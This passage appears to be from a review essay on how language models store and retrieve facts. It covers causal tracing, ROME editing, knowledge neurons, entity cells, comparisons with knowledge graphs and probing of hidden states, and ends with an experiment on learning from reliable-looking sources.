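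Some attention heads seem to store facts themselves. Geva and colleagues examined the heads' weights for mappings from a word in the subject to the right answer. They found such a mapping in 30% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the mappings were spread over about 150 heads, and the most frequently used heads held hundreds each. The method is approximate because it feeds the heads raw word vectors instead of the enriched vectors they normally receive. Still, the result fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLPs can memorise biographies. The link between Beats Music and Apple, for example, could be stored partly in the early MLPs and partly in an attention head in a much later layer.

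### Tracing doesn't predict where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is larger. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

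Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model. Some facts seemed to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet editing layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

The correlation is weak partly because ROME works at almost every layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer the researchers tested except the last. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the result was much the same when they scored paraphrases, used ordinary fine-tuning, or tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across these variants, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

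Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from another. This could happen because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. As a toy example, suppose layer 5 adds $x$, which represents the old answer, and someone edits layer 9 so that it adds $3y$, where $y$ represents the new answer and $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. The final vector is $x + 3y$. If only these two answers compete, the model gives the new one a probability of 88%. Layer 5 hasn't changed, so undoing the edit would bring back the old answer.

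A case study by Benz and colleagues seems to show this kind of override. They asked GPT-2 XL where Elon Musk was born and converted the residual stream into words at each layer. Before the edit, a South African association first appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. A revised fact should presumably follow about the same path through the layers as the original, so the edit seems to have inserted a separate and much stronger signal. This is only one example, and testing many facts the same way would give more convincing evidence.

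The experiments so far can answer three different questions:

| Question | Typical experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the model access the fact? | Restore or block activations while the model answers | The weights that supplied the fact may be elsewhere |
| Where can someone change the fact? | Edit the weights of one layer and test the new answer | The old fact may still be there, with the edit overriding it |
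| Where does the model store the fact? | Remove or replace weights, then try other phrasings and further training to bring the fact back | A better method might still recover the fact |

Causal tracing and attention blocking test how a model accesses a fact, and ROME tests whether the fact can be changed. Neither kind of evidence establishes where the fact is stored, as the toy memory shows. If $W = xk^\top$, suppressing $k$ before it reaches the matrix removes the fact from the output but leaves $W$ unchanged. Dugan and colleagues came much closer to testing storage by swapping MLPs, but only in one-layer transformers.

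*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit can be weak evidence of where a model stores something. An earlier method had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a seven-billion-parameter model as encoding truthfulness, and simple edits to those heads worked much better than edits to random heads. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to matching the results of retraining the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own. The chosen heads had looked special only because the simple edits were poor ones for other heads. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a fact, so the result may not carry over exactly to facts. However, ROME also searches for a value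 that produces the desired answer, so it might succeed at a layer even if the fact isn't stored there.

The original hypothesis can be partly defended. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact, so they wouldn't necessarily expect edits to succeed at only one layer. Hase and colleagues themselves accept that tracing helped reveal the role of MLPs at the last subject token, and that ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. I would therefore separate the general claim that these MLPs matter for recalling facts about a subject from the claim that tracing can find the layer that holds a particular fact, which is the only one the mismatch seriously undermines.

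Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a more detailed explanation of the mismatch. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the vector at Merkel's name from a certain layer upward to find the earliest layer after which it needed no more processing. Then they looked for layers the vector could skip. In their illustration, the name's starting vector goes straight into layer 4, and layer 4's output goes straight into layer 8. The layers in between receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" instead of "English", the skipped layers weren't necessary.

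For most facts, the shortest route found ran through several non-adjacent layers. Most facts also had at least one backup route, usually longer and through deeper layers. An edit could therefore work by disrupting any necessary step, even if the information comes from somewhere else.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store each fact across several layers. Their experiment supports this less directly than it supports distributed retrieval, because a fact could be stored in one layer even if the model needs five to retrieve it. They note that a layer needed for retrieval may extract part of the answer from the weights, but it may also just prepare the vector for another layer or convert the result into a usable form.

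### Do knowledge neurons hold knowledge?

Other researchers have looked for facts in individual neurons, the key-value pairs that make up an MLP. In 2022, Dai and colleagues coined the term "knowledge neurons" for small groups of two to five neurons that they associated with a single fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, describe how the method scores a neuron. If $\bar{w}$ is its normal activation on a prompt and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when its activation is $w$, the score is

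$$\alpha = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\gamma = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The integral adds up the effect of raising the neuron from zero to its normal level. With everything else fixed, this equals the drop in probability from switching the neuron off. Dai and colleagues showed that suppressing their knowledge neurons made the right answer less likely, but this was almost guaranteed on the prompts used to select the neurons. Their finding that other outputs remained largely unaffected is more informative.

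Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts and could be located about as precisely. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often describes a plural one. The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together more than a rule of grammar.

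Suppressing the neurons also had small effects, reversing at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

They also tested ROME and found that its edits often failed to carry over to closely related statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", links between particular words that don't amount to knowledge.

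The Canada example is weaker evidence than it looks. Meng and colleagues said from the start that their edits work in only one direction and that reversing a statement requires a second edit, which is how a key-value memory behaves. The example shows that the weights don't work like a database that can be searched from either end, but they could still store the fact in one direction. Whether that counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition.

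The toothache example is more of a problem, because a fact should still hold when a word is replaced with a synonym, and ROME's edit depended on the exact words in its key. This may be a fault in the edit and not in how the model stored the original fact, since the model recommended a dentist for both wordings before the edit.

The grammar results are evidence against a special mechanism for facts, but they don't show that the same weights handle facts and grammar, because the search found different neurons for each. An MLP could still contain separate groups of neurons for the two, as a weaker form of the localization claim would allow. Many researchers still hold that MLPs store facts, and in 2026 Garcia and colleagues described the probing and editing experiments as strong evidence for this view. I think the experiments that switch MLPs off are strong evidence, but the editing experiments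 add less than they once seemed to.

### Repeating the experiments on newer models

Most of this early work used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model knew. In the GPT and Llama families, the early MLPs at the last subject token again had large effects. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built from them, early attention layers also had large effects.

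Their follow-up tests gave conflicting results. They first restored the subject's activations but kept one component's most important layers corrupted, as Meng and colleagues had done. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, doing this to the MLPs removed 84% of the recovery, while doing it to attention removed only 8%. By that test, Qwen looks much like the older models. The researchers then switched off each component's output over five layers and counted how many words related to the subject remained among the model's top predictions. In this test, blocking early attention caused a large drop in Qwen's count.

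Choe and colleagues trust the complete switch-off more, because information can bypass a partial block in attention, and they conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. It seems at least as likely that early attention is needed to gather the pieces of a name at its last token, so that an MLP can recognise the whole name. Recall would then fail without early attention, wherever the model stores the facts. The differences between model families aren't very consistent either. In the same test, Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention and Llama 3.1 8B on early MLPs.

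*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* covers four models, including Dream, a model initialised from Qwen that generates text by filling in masked words. All four had the early MLP site at the last subject token and the late attention site at the answer. Qwen and Dream also had a smaller effect in early attention. Switching off MLPs confirmed that the early site matters. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found something similar in models that take spoken questions. In the language part of the network, MLPs in the middle layers had the largest effect, but the layers that process sound also contributed.

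The average pattern holds up well, and not only in GPT-2, but it is much less stable for individual facts. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL using three wordings of the prompt, which gave layers 12, 16 and 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 14 and 18. If each fact were stored in one layer that tracing could find, rephrasing the prompt shouldn't change the result. The researchers chose these few examples as demonstrations, but the examples fit what Hase and colleagues found across hundreds of facts. An average over 1,000 prompts can have a clear peak even when the individual results are scattered around it.

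### Neurons for particular entities

Some of the most specific evidence so far concerns entities, such as people and places, rather than single facts about them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one entity regardless of what is asked about it. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

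They took 200 popular entities and gave each model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For every neuron, they measured the activation at the last token of the name, relative to its usual level on unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

so that a neuron had to respond both strongly and consistently. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, for example, while one with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 12 scores only 12.

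In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The search covered all layers, so the method didn't force this result. The top neuron usually stayed the same when the researchers misspelled "Barack Obama", spelled out "FBI" or wrote "Paris" in other scripts. This suggests that, at least for famous names, the neuron responds to the entity rather than to one string of letters. A memory would need this kind of key to treat different names for the same thing alike.

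To test whether the model uses these cells, the researchers multiplied their activations by negative numbers. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12 on a scale where 1 is normal, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppression selectively impaired recall without disrupting the model generally. However, multiplying by −3 makes a cell add the opposite of its usual output instead of just switching it off, which could interfere with recall even if the model doesn't need the cell.

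The researchers also used injection to test whether activating an entity's cell could recover a fact when the name was missing. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average vector of many entities. Then they set Obama's cell to a high value at that position. They tried this on 109 questions that the model answered correctly when it saw the real name. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. Activating the right cell recovered the answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a different entity's cell and 1.8% for the average vector alone.

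The difference from the controls is far too large to be due to chance, but 63.3% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers tried nine injection strengths for each entity and reported the best result. They also tested only entities that had passed the suppression test and questions the model could already answer.

The results were weaker in other model families:

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, entities that passed the injection test |
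| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Injection seems to work about as often in OLMo as in Qwen2.5, but suppressing a neuron in OLMo also impaired recall about the control entity. Even the newer Qwen3-8B gave less clear results than Qwen2.5. It's unclear why Qwen2.5 stands out, but other models may spread an entity over several neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so these neurons largely survive ordinary later training.

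Even in Qwen2.5, some neurons are assigned to more than one entity. In the full list, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Each pair has a word or a close association in common, so these neurons may respond to something broader than one entity.

Yona and colleagues describe the cells as access points to facts that are distributed over other parts of the network. This seems the most natural interpretation, since suppressing Obama's cell affects questions about him in general, not just one fact. But the cell's output vector could contain several of his attributes directly. Researchers could test this by injecting the cell while holding the later MLPs at that position to their outputs for an average entity. If the model still named Obama's spouse, those MLPs wouldn't be needed to supply the fact, although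 it could still come from an attention head.

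## How does a model's knowledge differ from a database or knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph is a database of triples, with entities as its nodes and relations as the links between them. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a language model might replace such a database. Nobody would have to design the categories or label any text, and users could ask about any relation in ordinary language.

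To test the idea, the researchers turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had several models rank about 21,000 words to fill it. They scored each model by the share of facts for which it ranked the right word first. For comparison, they built a knowledge graph with a relation extraction system, a program that reads sentences and outputs triples. They gave this program sentences known to express the tested facts and helped it match names to entities.

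On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, BERT-large scored 32.3% and the extraction system 33.8%. Always choosing each relation's most common object would have scored 22%. BERT-large's result was impressive for a model that had only learned to fill gaps in text. It did best on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", with 74.5%, but scored only 1.4% on a separate set of birth dates. Petroni and colleagues warned that it might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, describes follow-up tests in which BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added a negation or an irrelevant statement to the prompt.

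Petroni and colleagues used one sentence template per relation, so they argued that their scores were a lower bound, because another wording might retrieve more facts. They defended using a single template by comparing the model to a database, which also fails if a user asks for "is-working-for" when the relation's name is "works-for". But a database rejects the wrong name, while a model answers every wording, possibly with a different answer each time.

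### One record for every query

In a well-designed database, every query about a fact reads the same record. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models behave this way, using 328 templates for 38 relations. "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should be completed with the same television network, but the model in their example gave two different answers.

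The models chose only among plausible answers, such as cities for a birthplace, which made the task easier. Even so, BERT-large, the most consistent model, gave the same answer to both wordings in only 61.1% of pairs. It got 65.7% of facts right with at least one wording but only 29.5% with all of them. Consistency alone isn't knowledge, since a program that always gave the most common answer would be perfectly consistent but right only 23% of the time.

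Newer models are much less sensitive to wording. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared questions that stayed close to the source text with natural rephrasings. They found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. These tests compared overall distributions of scores, so they could have missed cases where a model failed on some facts under one wording and on different facts under the other.

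Changing the task is a more demanding test than changing the wording. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) studied six tasks that use the same fact: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option from a list, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true. If all six tasks draw on one store, a fact that becomes available in one task during training should also become available in the others, once the model can do those tasks at all.

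They examined 105 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish such copies. The 230 test facts covered capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. A fact $f$ "emerges" on a task $t$ at the first checkpoint where the average probability of the right answer, adjusted for chance, exceeds 0.6. The task itself emerges when at least a quarter of the facts have passed that threshold. A shared store then predicts

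$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\, E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where $E(f,t)$ is the checkpoint at which the fact emerges on this task, $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the earliest at which it emerges on any other task, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the one at which the task emerges. As an illustration, suppose the model can first answer an open question about France's capital at checkpoint 30, and multiple choice emerges at checkpoint 40. By checkpoint 40, it should also pick Paris from a list.

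This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-task pairs that could test it, and for 50.3% of pairs in a model with 32 billion parameters. The criterion is strict because it counts a fact that emerges one checkpoint late as a failure, and counts a task as learned when the model may still fail on three quarters of the facts. Some of the failures may therefore come from tasks that the model was still learning. A separate analysis, less open to this objection, tested whether scores depend only on the sum of a fact's difficulty and a task's difficulty. In the finished 7B model, 23% of the variation in scores came from particular combinations of fact and task that departed from this sum.

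### Different weights for different tasks

Elhelo and colleagues then looked for the parts of a network that support one fact in one task. They worked with four other models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each pair, an optimisation procedure chose a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that had to meet three requirements:

- **Necessity:** Switching the set off should reduce the right answer to chance level. For an open question about France's capital, the probability of "Paris" should fall towards zero.
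- **Sufficiency:** The researchers replace "France" with a meaningless placeholder, so the model can no longer tell which country the question is about. Copying in the set's activations from a normal run should bring back "Paris".
- **Specificity:** Neither intervention should affect other capitals in the same task, or France's capital in other tasks.

The researchers tested the sets on wordings that the procedure had not used. In their representative result, for official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on other tasks and other facts changed by at most 8%. Copying in the activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The procedure prevented the sets for one fact from sharing components, but the sets were almost separate even without that rule.

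These results show that researchers can disable a fact in one task while leaving it available in others. They are weaker evidence that the model stores the fact several times. The procedure rewarded separation, so it would tend to find separable sets wherever they exist. A model that stored the fact once but reached it by a different route for each kind of question could also pass all three tests, because blocking one route would leave the others open. As with causal tracing, the interventions may show how a model reaches a fact rather than where it stores it.

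Elhelo and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Using facts about which countries landmarks are in, they switched off Gemma-2-9B's set of weights for the task they were testing. Direct answers lost 20% to 72% of their accuracy, while answers after reasoning lost 12% to 30%. The researchers then switched off the set for a different task, choosing the one that did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8%, while answers after reasoning lost 11% to 31%. They conclude that reasoning draws on the weights of several tasks. That would explain both results, but part of the second difference may arise because the procedure chose sets that spared direct answers on other tasks and had no such constraint for reasoning.

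The study has other limits, which its authors acknowledge. It covers only facts that fit into triples, and the experiments on weights use only facts that the models already handled well in every task. It doesn't count how many sets could support the same fact, and other components may contribute in ways the method misses.

The same study also contains some of the best evidence for the knowledge-base analogy. Facts that first emerged on a task where the model had to produce the answer often carried over to other tasks. For example, facts that emerged when the model filled in a blank carried over reliably to open questions. Leaving out transfer to true-or-false judgements, facts from producing tasks carried over in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with 3% to 42% for facts that first emerged on a task of choosing or judging. This difference makes sense, since someone can pick the right option from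 a list with only a vague idea of the answer. A model that can produce a fact seems to have something closer to a general record of it.

### Lookup in both directions

A knowledge graph that links Tom Cruise to his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, can use that link to answer a question about either of them. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name Cruise's mother but not Pfeiffer's son. Across 1,000 celebrities, it identified a parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question.

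This comparison can't show the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. So the researchers also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the sentences gave the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Training on sentences that gave the name first also failed to carry over to the reverse order. When prompted with the description, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

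Models can easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights, not in a general inability to reverse a statement. It matches the associative memory, which needs a separate entry for each direction of lookup.

Other training methods can teach a model the missing direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

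The gap is smaller in more recent models but still there. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the gap from nine percentage points to two.

In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question about Pfeiffer's son puts the name "Tom Cruise" in the prompt, so the model can recall Cruise's mother in the familiar direction and check whether she matches. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model first writes down some candidates. Neither result requires the model to store the association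 in both directions.

### Clean updates

Suppose someone edits a model so that the musician Prince has an additional brother, Nicholas Carminowe. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to define what a successful edit should do. Prince should now be Carminowe's sibling, and Carminowe's profession should be included among those of Prince's siblings. Carminowe should also be a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, and of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister, and Prince's mother should stay the same.

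The researchers built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with questions of these six kinds, and tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact effectively but often failed to change the facts that followed from it. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned entities led to more logical errors. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that results were worst on questions that combined the edited fact with another fact, and that performance falls further as the number of steps grows.

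This fits how an editor such as ROME works, since it changes the response to one kind of query. The results of Elhelo and colleagues suggest that an edit aimed at one task may also leave the old fact available in another.

Databases don't update themselves completely either. If a knowledge graph records both Lionel Messi's team and his country of residence, changing the team won't change the country. But a graph does combine linked facts when it is queried. If an editor changes the entry for Prince's brother, a query for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records returns the new brother without any further edit. Listing Prince as the new brother's sibling may need a second entry or an explicit rule.

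Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights. *RIPPLECOT* extends this approach with worked chains of reasoning. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead uses logical rules to identify the facts that should change along with the edited one. Both methods add, from outside the model, some of the structure that a knowledge graph's links would provide.

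### Reliable retrieval

A correctly written query will return any entry a database contains, but a language model can fail to produce a fact that is stored in its weights. Calderon and colleagues measured how often this happens using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

A fact counted as stored if the model could supply the missing words when given the passage leading up to them, either by continuing the passage or by answering a question at the end of it. For a stored fact to count as directly recalled, the model had to answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction, and get each one right more than half the time.

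GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. Reasoning reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. Facts from rarely visited pages were particularly hard to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of them, nearly as many as for popular pages (99.5%). But it directly recalled only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for popular pages.

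The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions, because passing one of two tests is much easier than passing all four. The passage, over 100 words on average, might also help a model work out an answer it hadn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the information was there. Reasoning helped the models designed for it recall 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5% to 20% of those that didn't seem to be stored.

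### Do hidden states know more than the output?

Another way to look for unrecalled facts is to train a probe on a model's hidden states, the activations inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some method of scoring could separate right answers from wrong ones:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

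One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is easy to get wrong because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate each answer was higher for the right answer in three pairs. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, the probability of "True" was higher for the right answer in five. A linear probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

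Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe beat the best score based on outputs by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's text answers did. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes consistently chose the right option more often than the models did.

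Several studies from 2026 found much less hidden knowledge. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models on three knowledge benchmarks. They used 50 labelled questions to find the direction in the hidden states that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones on average. In all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, this direction did 3.4 to 26 percentage points worse than the best way of reading the model's choice among lettered options. But on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, it did better than the outputs for 11 of the 12 models.

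Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how ordinary bias in a model's output can look like hidden knowledge. They asked a small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half the conclusions didn't follow. A probe distinguished the two kinds with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" achieved 0.89. Its score for "yes" was too high throughout, and correcting it by a constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage over these scores almost disappeared. The task was logic with all the premises in the prompt, so it doesn't directly test recall from the weights.

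Even when hidden states help, the gains can be small. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a strong detector based on outputs and improved its score by 0.002 to 0.06 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that they improved on predictions from the prompt alone by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

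A successful probe may also be detecting something other than the fact. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. In standard tests, probes using the model's own hidden states did no better than probes using another model's, so they may largely measure how hard a question is. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

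The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compare the probes with different kinds of output. Armstrong and colleagues' direction beat the probability of the answer text in 34 of 36 cases. It lost only when the model could see the options and choose a letter. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues found that models were better at judging a proposed answer than at generating it. Both results support the view that models can recognise many facts they fail to produce. It is still unclear whether hidden states contain much more than a well-designed question could bring out. The multiple-choice results from 2025 suggest that they do, but a bias towards certain options, like the bias towards "yes", could account for some of the probes' advantage.

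### Complete listing

A database can list everything it contains, or every entry that meets a condition, such as all the people born in Florence. Wikidata is missing many true facts, but a user can find out exactly which facts it contains. Language models have no equivalent operation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction* (2021) built graphs from models' answers to a series of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Such a graph covers only the questions that someone thought to ask.

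Relations with several right answers show the difficulty. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", BERT-large's top five answers were India, Uganda, Tanzania, China and Pakistan. The model ranks every word in its vocabulary, but the ranking doesn't show where the true answers stop. In tests by Petroni and colleagues, BERT-large scored 24.3% on such relations, compared with 36.7% for the extraction system. They removed the other right answers from the ranking before scoring, so the score doesn't measure whether the model could give a full list.

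Asking a model the same question many times doesn't always produce the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues had to add the reference answer by hand for 64% of their questions, because it hadn't appeared among 1,000 samples. In some of those cases, the probe still ranked it first.

### A source for each entry

None of these tests requires a model to identify where a fact came from. One of the collections that Petroni and colleagues used pairs every fact with a supporting passage from Wikipedia, but they scored only the missing word. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the missing word, even if it retains no trace of the passage.

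The reversal curse and the recall failures affect how we should test whether a model links facts to their sources. If a document names its source before it states a fact, asking for the source of the fact reverses the training order, so a model may fail to answer even if its weights still link the two. A model that can pick the source from a list may still be unable to name it unprompted.

| Property | Database or knowledge graph | Language model |
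| --- | --- | --- |
| One record for all queries | Every query reads the same entry | Wording now matters little on average, but a fact available in one task is often unavailable in another |
| Lookup in both directions | One link works from either end | Recall is weaker against the training order: 74% instead of 82.9% for GPT-5 |
| Clean updates | Queries that pass through a changed entry use the new value, but related entries may need their own edits | Edits change the target fact but often miss its consequences |
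| Reliable retrieval | A correct query returns any stored entry | GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% to 34% of test facts directly |
| Complete listing | The system can list all its entries | Users can only ask one question at a time, and repeated sampling misses facts |
| A source for each entry | Each entry can have a source field, which may be empty | There is no such field, so the model would have to learn the link in training |

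## Do models learn more from sources that look reliable?

A source could affect how much a model learns even if the model keeps no link between the fact and the source. Suppose an encyclopedia article strengthens a fact in the weights by 0.6, a forum post strengthens it by 0.2, and the weights contain only the total. A strength of 0.6 could then come from one encyclopedia article or three forum posts, so nobody could work out the source from it.

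To learn more from sources that look reliable, a model would have to work out during training which sources are reliable, because nobody labels them. The best evidence that models can do this comes from an experiment with meaningless tags.

### Two random tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about 4,000 famous people. Each person had six questions, such as when they were born and what they did. The researchers replaced most of the names with random aliases, so a training text might ask what "xyz" did and give the answer "queen".

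Other training texts, which the researchers call definitions, identified the person behind each alias. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they meant nothing to the model before the experiment.

In the first stage of training, the definitions of 1,000 aliases carried a reliable tag and always agreed with the answers to questions about those aliases. The definitions of another 1,000 carried an unreliable tag and never agreed with the answers. For example, an alias with the unreliable tag might be defined as Socrates, but the answers to questions about it would be false of Socrates. The definitions and questions were in separate texts, so the model could only learn which tag was reliable by connecting them.

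After the first stage, the model answered new questions about reliably defined aliases better than questions about aliases with no definition, so it had learned from the reliable definitions. Unreliable definitions made its answers slightly worse than no definition did, so it had learned some of those too.

The second stage tested whether the tags had changed how the model learned. It consisted only of definitions, for people and aliases that weren't in the first stage. The researchers gave 320 definitions the reliable tag, 320 the unreliable tag and 320 a third tag that was new to the model. Because this stage had no questions, the tags were the only clue to which definitions were reliable, and using that clue did not reduce the training error. The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases and counted the answers that fitted the definitions.

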